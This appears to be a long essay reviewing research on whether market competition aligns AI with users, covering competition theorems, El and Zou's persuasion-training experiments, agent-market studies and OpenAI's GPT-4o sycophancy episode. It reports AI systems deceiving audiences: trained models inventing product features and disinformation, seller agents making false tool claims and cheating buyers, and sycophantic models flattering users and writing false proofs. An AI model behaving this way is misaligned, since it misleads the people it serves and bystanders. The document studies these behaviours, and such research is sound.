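To see whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AI opinions can match a person's opinions better than any single AI does. In the first test, a language model stood in for the person. They told GPT-4.1 mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an everyday person with common sense. They then had GPT-4.1 reword that instruction 100 times and treated each version as a slightly misaligned AI. The best combination of all 100 versions had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the target was real people's average rating, and the best combination reduced squared error by about 75 percent.

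A simple average of the versions did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single AI. The best weighted combinations drew on about 18 of the 100 versions for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. Results were similar when the simulated AIs had distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian's and a legal analyst's, or an action fan's and a romance fan's.

A third test used OpinionQA, a dataset that contains Americans' answers to Pew opinion surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each of four surveys. The best combination of models consistently came closer to these people's answers than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

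The ETHICS test favors the theory. Rewordings of one prompt are likely to stray from the original in many small and different directions, which lets their errors cancel, whereas companies that train on similar data for similar customers may all stray the same way. OpinionQA is a better test because it uses real people and separately trained models. But none of the three tests measures quite what the theorems require, which is that the combination be close for every action and every set of facts. A low average error can hide large errors in particular cases.

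Collina and colleagues also simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one AI, with up to five or six providers. They let the providers take turns offering more helpful advice than their rivals, and they searched separately for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. In that equilibrium, she did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and sometimes only that well. In most cases, adding a second provider already helped her significantly. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition does not always help when the condition fails.

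### Many users: personalised and shared models

The first paper's model has only one user, or many users who want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to users who want different things, and find that the results depend heavily on whether providers can treat them differently. A provider of a personalised model can commit to a separate conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with a memory of past conversations might. A provider of a shared model has to use the same rule for everyone, as when it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

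The condition for personalised models resembles the earlier one. Each provider's utility must split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and for every user some non-negative weighted sum of the providers' parts must come close to her own utility. The biases then cancel for each user separately. If some group of providers meets this condition, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knows only what every provider in the group knows. This is because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what it tells the others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that users will get a crucial piece of information that only one company has.

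With a shared model, the same condition allows a very bad outcome. In a version of the paper's counterexample with small numbers, two users want to know which of ten investment funds will do best. Picking the best fund is worth 0.9 to a user, picking any other fund is worth nothing, and keeping the money in cash is worth 0.1. A blind guess is therefore worth 0.09 on average, slightly less than cash. Two providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 picks the best fund and 0.75 if user 2 stays in cash. Provider 2 has the same interests with the users swapped.

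With a shared model, a provider that informs user 1 also informs user 2. If both providers withhold the answer, both users keep their cash and each provider gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the answer would get only 0.25, so neither does, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. With personalised models, provider 1 can tell user 1 the answer and withhold it from user 2, while provider 2 does the reverse. Both users then pick the right fund. Competition leaves each provider with 0.25, less than the 0.75 it would get if both withheld the answer.

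Shared models don't always fail in this example. If both providers already tell the truth, neither gains by going silent, because the users would consult the other one. So competition allows a good outcome here but no longer guarantees it, and the providers have reason to prefer the bad one.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee. Each provider's utility must be close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user must have positive weight in at least one provider's sum. Provider 1 in the fund example violates this condition because it wants user 2 to do badly. If the condition holds and providers can reveal everything they know, every user does well even with shared models. If they can't, providers can use a shared model's first exchange to identify the type of user and tailor the rest of the conversation. This recovers most of the benefit of personalisation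 as long as losing one round does little harm.

The guarantee for shared models can also be lost when a new user arrives. In another of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user the truth, which gives her a utility of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider wants to keep uninformed, so it stops giving information to either user, and the first user's utility falls to two-thirds. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives.

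Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA again to test both conditions, this time with demographic groups as the users. Errors were 30 to 40 percent larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one, although the two errors measure somewhat different things. Adding models improved the fit, but some groups remained harder to match than others. Very conservative people were consistently the hardest political group to match, and people who earned $100,000 or more were the hardest income group in the 2021 survey. The hardest groups had errors 5 to 20 percent above the average for their category. The richest group is therefore not always the best matched, but the models in this test were not competing for customers.

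### What the theorems assume about the market

The theorems support a strong form of the claim that firms follow demand, because these providers serve users well even though that is not their goal. The rest of the case for the market is that demand counts people fairly, shows what they value and covers everyone affected. The theorems mostly assume these claims or leave them out.

Even the claim about firms requires users who can compare providers. The user must know how well each AI would serve her on average and draw the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues concede that their results depend on "computationally implausible behavior" and hope to find methods that require less. A large company can run a trial before it signs a contract, but a trial exposes bias only where the company can check the answers. A doctor, for example, may never find out that another drug would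 have worked better. The theorems also assume that the user knows what is good for her.

A bias that all providers share is a more serious problem. Suppose the two drug makers have the same owners, so that each gains a bonus of 0.3 from any prescription. Some patients would do slightly better without a drug, with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Each company gets 0.7 if such a patient takes a drug (0.4 plus the 0.3 bonus) and 0.5 otherwise, so neither has a reason to tell the doctor, and no set of weights can cancel a bonus that both companies receive. If such patients are rare enough that the doctor keeps following the advice, it is an equilibrium for both companies to stay silent about them, and adding a third provider with the same owners would not change this.

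AI systems share some tendencies, including *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested ten models on false mathematical statements and found widespread sycophancy. Even GPT-5, the strongest of them, produced "proofs" for 29 percent of the statements. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that the median rate of sycophancy across 13 assistants was 50 percent under direct questioning and 79 percent when the user argued. If customers reward agreement, every provider has the same reason to supply it. The consequences are less clear. In an experiment for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people's behaviour became less polarised on average after they talked to a chatbot, even though it was sycophantic.

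Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may therefore overstate how diverse a set of models is. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such findings depend heavily on which models and questions researchers include and on how much agreement they expect from independent models.

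The market alignment condition concerns what providers want, so providers can share a mistaken belief without violating it. The user still matches the benchmark, because a perfectly aligned AI with the same faulty knowledge would repeat the mistake, but the benchmark is worse. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for the argument from random error, which requires providers to miss the user's utility independently. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) comes closer to showing a common slant. When judging which sentences in a text matter, models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with human readers.

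### Money and outsiders

These models have no payments or user budgets, and a provider can give each user a different conversation rule for free. These assumptions rule out the conflict between rich and poor users over a single default. Because informing a poor user is also free, a provider that cares about her even slightly will do it if the conditions hold exactly.

When the conditions hold only approximately, unequal weights matter again. With shared models that can reveal everything, a user can fall short of the benchmark by up to 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any suitable provider gives her utility. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.04 for a user with a weight of 0.5. For a user with a weight of 0.02 it is 1, the whole utility scale, so she has no meaningful guarantee. If providers' weights follow spending, as in Negishi's theorem, the users without a guarantee will be those with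 little money. The OpinionQA test can't show whether this happens, because it counts every demographic group equally in each provider's utility.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a related market in which firms can't freely tailor their products. Platforms choose from a fixed list of AI models and compete for users. One example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform adopts a different model, each group goes to the one it prefers, and average welfare is 0.85. When a third model with broad appeal becomes available, both platforms switch to it and average welfare falls to 0.84, so giving the platforms more choice leaves users slightly worse off. In the simulations by Collina and colleagues, by contrast, adding providers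 tended to help the user, partly because any provider could adopt whatever rule would win her over.

People outside the transaction don't appear in these models. The patient in the drug example does well only because the doctor wants her to. If the doctor cared about a fee for each prescription instead, the benchmark, a perfectly aligned AI, would help the doctor earn more fees. The theorems are therefore about direct alignment. A scruple that all providers share counts as one more common bias. If every provider dislikes helping with fraud, no weighted average of their utilities matches a fraudster's, and the theorems guarantee him nothing. If a single provider with the same interests as the fraudster enters the market, the theorems guarantee him results as good as a perfectly aligned assistant would give him.

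## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

The theorems on competing providers assume that a user knows how well each AI serves her. Shoppers, voters and readers often don't know, so they can be won over by a falsehood that is more persuasive than the truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences that couldn't check what they read. The models became more persuasive, and most of them also produced more harmful text. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the name to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, by way of a 2014 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander used the god Moloch to stand for races to the bottom that nobody wants.

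### Training on the audience's choices

El and Zou set up contests in sales, elections and social media. A model wrote a sales pitch from the Amazon description of an electronic product, a campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography, or a post from a news article. El and Zou always instructed it to stay faithful to the source. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each setting had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

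OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 members of the audience. They were characters from a film dataset, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They saw the competing messages but not the source behind them.

The simpler training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, works as follows:

1. The model writes two messages from the same source, with a passage of reasoning before each.
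2. Each character comments on the two messages and picks one. The message with more votes wins.
3. Training discards the loser and makes the model more likely to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it.

Training minimises the average of −log π(m | a), where π(m | a) is the probability that the model, given the source a, writes the winning message and its reasoning, m.

El and Zou's other method, *text feedback*, keeps these steps but also trains the model to predict what all 20 characters said about the two messages. For each comment t, it adds −log π(t | a, m₁, m₂) to the quantity that training minimises. Unlike votes, which show only which pitch won, comments may include a reason, such as that the customer liked the part about the material. Neither method's formula contains a term for whether a message is true.

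### Gains and harms from the same runs

El and Zou then had the characters choose between messages from the trained and untrained versions of each model. If the two versions did equally well, the trained one would be chosen 50 percent of the time. They also used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains from one model or training method with harms from another, so the table below matches each gain with the harms from the same run.

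| Setting and model | Training method | Choices won | Harmful messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.43% (+57%) |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% (+6%) |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
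| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97% (+22%); populism 26.69% → 30.01% (+12%) |
| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%); populism 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) |
| Elections, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%); populism 23.02% → 24.45% (+6%) |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%); populism 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
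| Social media, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | Disinformation 1.66% → 3.97% (+139%); unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.69% (+6%) |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%); unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | Disinformation 7.78% → 6.64% (−15%); unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.24% (+27%) |
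| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%); unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

Some of the large percentage changes involve very few messages. Qwen's 57 percent rise in misrepresentation means about 15 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. El and Zou ran the judge three times, and it flagged 7 to 11 of Qwen's pitches before training and 13 to 17 after rejection fine-tuning, so the difference is probably real. For Llama, it flagged 18 to 26 before and 22 to 28 after, which could easily be noise. Qwen's social media posts are much clearer evidence because the share with disinformation nearly tripled under text feedback. Llama's share fell under both methods, even though its posts also became more popular.

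The gains and harms are also less closely linked than the idea of a bargain implies. Qwen's sales pitches had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation and almost no gain in sales. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case includes only three models, an untrained one and two trained versions of it. Some of the harm may come from training a model on its own output, regardless of what the audience likes. The experiments didn't include a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have helped to separate this effect from that of training on the audience's preferences.

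The results also depend on how each harm was defined. For "disinformation", the judge checked only for numbers that were not in the source. It caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from at least 78 to 80. But it would miss a false claim without a number, and it would flag a true statistic taken from elsewhere. The misrepresentation test used the language of American consumer law, covering unfair or deceptive business practices. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 sampled sales pitches, but on only 16 of 20 posts checked for unsafe encouragement.

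El and Zou also tested whether the gains carry over to real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. Chance would rarely produce such a result (p = 0.00016), but this calculation assumes the choices were independent, and each person made about 24 of them.

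This is good evidence that the trained model persuades people, but not that it persuaded them with false claims. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 percent, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have been misleading. Among the simulated customers, even if every misleading pitch had won every vote, those pitches would explain at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points by which the trained Llama beat a tie. A seller could discard the misleading pitches and keep most of the gain, but someone would have to find them first, and customers who can't tell them from honest ones won't pay for the search.

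### What an audience can't check

Deception can spread without anyone asking for it. Suppose 2 percent of a model's pitches contain an invented feature, and such a pitch beats an honest one 90 percent of the time. About 3.6 percent of the winning pitches will then contain an invented feature. The model trains on the winners, so it learns to invent features more often. An instruction to be truthful has no effect on which pitch wins.

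As with Mark's recommendation model, whether this is a failure of direct alignment depends on what the seller wanted. Either way, much of the harm falls on other people. The buyer gets the wrong watch case, and an honest rival loses a sale. In an election, the result also affects people who voted against the winner. El and Zou point out that companies usually pay for such harm only when a court finds them liable.

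In the election contest, each of the 20 voters had one vote, yet disinformation rose for both models under both training methods. The simulated customers had no budgets, and each made one choice between two pitches. Unequal wealth therefore can't explain any of the increases, and equal budgets wouldn't have prevented them. In the earlier example of a hundred users, giving everyone one vote changed the outcome because users knew which default they preferred, but equal votes don't help people who are choosing between claims they can't verify.

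The evidence that election training increases populist language is stronger than the evidence that it increases disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose in all four election runs, by 14 to 25 percent, but the average change in disinformation was zero. In sales, misrepresentation still rose by 18 percent on average. Populist language need not be deceptive, and El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling. They count it as a harm because it tends to oversimplify issues, undermine trust in institutions and divide people.

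A provider's own rules can also stop this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs.

### Larger models and real products

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the small number of simulated characters a significant limitation. The models are also very small by 2026 standards. Later experiments resolve some of these doubts.

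In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets out of real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. They ran every tool in advance, so they knew what each could deliver. AI agents acting as sellers then wrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds, and other agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. The sellers received no extra training. Each saw a real output from its own tool and was told only to get the tool selected more often.

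Sellers running on all five commercial models began to claim that their tools returned data they usually didn't. With four of the models, false claims on Amazon rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6. Buyers still did about as well as before, often slightly better, because the longer lists of features helped them tell good tools apart. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, false claims reached 5.6 per description, and sellers copied one another until the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then mostly picked whichever tool came first, and their success rate on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent they would have got by choosing at random.

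All the sellers faced the same incentive, so competition alone doesn't determine how much a model lies. Tang and colleagues conclude that only the sellers' restraint protected buyers in the milder markets. In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return was enough to restrain Gemini 3.8 Flash. But vendors write the instructions, and those with nearly useless tools gained most from the false claims.

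*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of haggling, comes closer to replicating El and Zou's training result. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or a seller using reinforcement learning, which makes profitable behaviour more likely. The trained agents got better prices and became less honest, by up to 0.72 points on an AI judge's scale from 0 to 4. In one version, the seller charged more on average than the goods were worth to the buyer. When the same model was trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, losing up to 14 percent of the possible gains from trade.

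Larger models misled each other even without this training. On an honesty scale where 1 means misleading but technically true, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew something the other side didn't. But the better-informed agents got less than half of the gains, so dishonesty doesn't always give an agent an advantage.

### Reputation, deposits and liability

A defender of markets would object that all these experiments leave out what keeps real sellers honest. Customers return goods, write reviews and shop elsewhere, and consumer law forbids deceptive sales practices. The buyer of the watch case will know when it arrives whether it is silicone. This is a fair criticism of El and Zou's sales contest, and researchers have since tested several of these checks.

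*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied merchants run by four models, the largest open one with 70 billion parameters. The merchants almost never made up product features when they had a distinctive product, but did so far more often when many merchants sold the same things. In that case, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false, even though they were told to be honest. AI shoppers preferred the listings with added features at least 80 percent of the time.

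Yang and colleagues then lowered a merchant's star rating, which reduced its sales, when it received more complaints than honest sellers receive by mistake. This protected buyers by shrinking the liars' sales, but the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in their rating also triggered a note telling them to reconsider their recent changes. When the merchants kept that lesson in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. Reputation can therefore make AI sellers more honest, provided that they connect lost sales with their own lies.

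Ratings also do less to deter cheating when a seller plans to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when it had no future sales to protect. The paper cites a similar finding about human sellers on eBay, who receive 44 percent more negative feedback before they leave the site.

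A deposit reduced cheating more than ratings alone. Sellers in this market earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 if they passed off a low-quality one as high-quality. Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit. If a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false, the buyer received the deposit minus a $1 fee, and the seller ended up losing $2 on the sale. Counterfeits fell from about 13 percent of sales to 3 percent, and both sellers and buyers earned more. When messages warning of a price war circulated among the sellers, however, the deposit hardly reduced cheating. With only five runs per condition, these results are tentative.

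Deposits and ratings help buyers only if they eventually learn whether they were cheated, and often they don't, as when a mechanic replaces a part that still worked. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1. Over 16 rounds of repeated trade, sellers kept defrauding buyers unless the sellers were instructed to care about others. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. In one-off trades, a rule that made sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market, although sellers could still overcharge.

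The defender's reply is therefore strongest for products that buyers can test and return, and much weaker for campaign speeches and news posts. A reader who shares a false death toll has usually paid nothing and can't get a refund. Voters can punish a dishonest candidate at the next election only if they have discovered the dishonesty by then.

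## Whether choices show what people value: consumer sovereignty and GPT-4o

People may keep using a chatbot even after they learn that it flatters them. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a reputation for flattery, and many users demanded it back. Long before chatbots, economists debating advertising argued over whether markets give people what they value or only what they ask for.

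### Hutt, Galbraith and Hayek

The economist William Harold Hutt popularised the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He called consumers sovereign when, as citizens, they have not given the state the power they hold through their ability "to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*). This means that buyers, rather than officials, direct production.

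Hutt meant consumer sovereignty as an ideal for judging economic systems. He didn't assume that buyers know what is good for them. He thought other people shape our tastes, complained about the "appalling taste of today" and doubted that persuasive advertising did society much good. As Desmarais-Tremblay reads him, his case rested on liberty and tolerance, which oblige us to put up with "tastes of which we are unable to approve". Persky (1993) puts more weight on Hutt's belief that consumer sovereignty keeps a society stable. On either reading, Hutt could have defended a market in flattering chatbots without claiming that flattery is good for anyone. People who say that markets align AI with human values need a stronger premise than his, because they treat purchases as evidence of what buyers value.

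Hutt also recognized that unequal wealth makes dollar votes unequal. In a 1932 letter he hoped to persuade the public that competition was as impartial as the ballot box, "excluding the complication of unequal distribution of wealth". He believed that everyone's preferences ought to have equal influence, and that poor people's numbers would partly make up for their lack of money, since the goods they buy often get cheaper to make as output grows. The same is partly true of AI, but the ninety poor users in the earlier example still lost to ten rich ones. Decades later, in the debate over how to make South Africa more democratic, Hutt proposed weighting votes in elections by income or taxes paid, to offset the effect of giving black citizens the vote.

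In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) disputed the assumption that satisfying people's wants makes them better off. He imagines a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring the demons on, we should applaud his search for shirts and squash. But if he bred them himself, and feeding them only stirs them up, he might do better to have fewer demons. Galbraith thought modern production worked like this, because people want what their neighbours have and firms pay advertisers to create new wants. The book's 1998 edition puts American advertising at about $110 billion in 1987. A hungry man needs no advertiser to tell him to eat, so Galbraith inferred that the wants advertisers can create are not very urgent. He concluded that economists could no longer assume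 that people are better off when an economy produces more.

Friedrich Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) accepts much of the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. Hayek argues that people learn nearly all their wants from others, except those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would long for novels if nobody had written any. He admits that his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, but finds it absurd to call the taste unimportant for that reason. Schools set out to create a want for literature, and nobody thinks a pupil's love of poetry is worthless because a teacher instilled it.

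Hayek granted that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this impossible, since each producer is only one influence among many. Rivals advertise too, and the example of other consumers is more powerful than any advertisement.

That leaves the factual question of how much control one seller has over one buyer. A chatbot is a harder case for Hayek than a detergent because it talks to each user in private, it may remember what they said last month, and its provider can retrain it to change its manner. Friends who might set a different example don't see the conversation. These differences make it less safe than it was in 1961 to assume that no provider can determine anyone's wants, though they don't prove that one can.

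### What a record of choices leaves out

Galbraith and Hayek argued about where wants come from. Later writers have asked whether people endorse the wants they act on, distinguishing revealed preferences from endorsed ones.

There is a good case for deferring to what people choose. An endorsed preference is often somebody else's guess. Perhaps most people would give up meat if they reflected for long enough, and perhaps they wouldn't. Most people who eat meat today also seem to think it acceptable, so a developer who builds an AI around the opposite conclusion is acting on the developer's own idea of where reflection leads. Choices can also express moral convictions, as when customers boycott a company. The gap between what people buy and what they endorse may be smaller than critics suppose. (Not every example helps, though. Many food companies promised to switch to cage-free eggs because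 campaigners pressed them, at a time when few shoppers bought such eggs.)

Critics reply that choices reflect other influences as well as values. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists impulse, social pressure and addiction. Choice data can't show whether someone who puts career before relationships does so out of ambition or because of pressure. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people may choose on false information or adapt their wishes to poor circumstances. Economists have tried to correct for such influences, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what a fully informed person would choose. But somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that can't be determined from the choices alone. This is a problem for both sides, because revealed preferences need correcting and whoever corrects them brings in a view of how people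 ought to live.

AI training makes the difficulty concrete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of choice that AI researchers most often use. It assumes that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to

exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose a flattering answer is worth 1 to a user, a candid answer is worth 0, and β is 2. The user then picks the flattering answer about 88 percent of the time. Now suppose that flattery is bad for the user, with a utility of −1, and that β is −2, so that the user tends to pick whatever is worse. The two minus signs cancel and the formula again gives 88 percent. No number of further choices between these two answers could distinguish the cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result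 by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem either.

Almost everyone assumes that people don't systematically seek out what is worse for them, but this assumption doesn't come from the data. For some products, such as cigarettes, many believe that people do sometimes choose what is worse for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating preference satisfaction as the goal, and that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant negotiated by its stakeholders. Such an assistant will sometimes give answers that its users rate poorly.

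### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the model. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

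OpenAI then tested the new version. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' judgement.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives more detail on that choice. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against the release, and that return rates had become key measures of success. Return visits matter to a company that sells subscriptions, and even more to one that sells advertising.

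The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's user test resembled a small market, in which people tried a product, liked it and came back for more. If choices reliably showed what people value, the company would have had no reason to describe the launch as "the wrong call" a week later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Users reveal long-term satisfaction too, so a defender of markets can reasonably say that OpenAI measured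 demand badly and that the episode doesn't discredit demand as a guide to what people value.

The defender can also point out that OpenAI acted quickly, partly in response to user feedback. But neither OpenAI post mentions lost customers, and few subscribers could have left over one weekend. The company seems to have acted because of complaints and its own staff's judgement.

Galbraith's theory only partly fits the update. Users already enjoyed being told they were right, and their ratings helped turn that pleasure into a product. Their attachment to GPT-4o itself fits his theory better, because nobody could have missed the model's company before OpenAI supplied it.

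### Withdrawal, protest and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and stopped letting ChatGPT users choose GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protest that followed. Some people had lost a tool their work depended on, and others grieved. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life".

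OpenAI gave way almost at once. Platformer dates the concession to Sunday 10 August, but Willison (2025) reproduced a message on 8 August saying that Plus subscribers could keep the model while the company watched usage to decide for how long. *‘We Hear You’: OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies. The following week, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI made GPT-4o a standard option on every paid plan, including Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

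Consumer sovereignty worked here for people who paid, but free users who had relied on GPT-4o just as much did not get it back.

OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that it had built what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives GPT-5.1's retirement date as 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o's.

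The 0.1 percent is hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) took it to mean about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Applied to the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025, it would mean 700,000. The total also includes free users, who could no longer choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. A headcount also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each person. People with some technical skill could still pay to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API for software developers.

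量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes supporters still campaigning to save GPT-4o in October 2026. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that others could run it. He complained that the company was retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release. OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest API version, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

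Flattery does not explain all of this attachment, since people dislike losing what they are used to whether or not it flattered them. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users were mourning that model too in November 2026 and found its successor inferior. On 2 August 2025, days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models.

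### What flattery does in experiments

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, who either considered a hypothetical dispute or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

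Critics of revealed preference would predict this pattern, since people preferred the system that left them less inclined to make peace. But being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. Some people apologise too readily, and a stranger reading one side of a quarrel can't always tell who should apologise.

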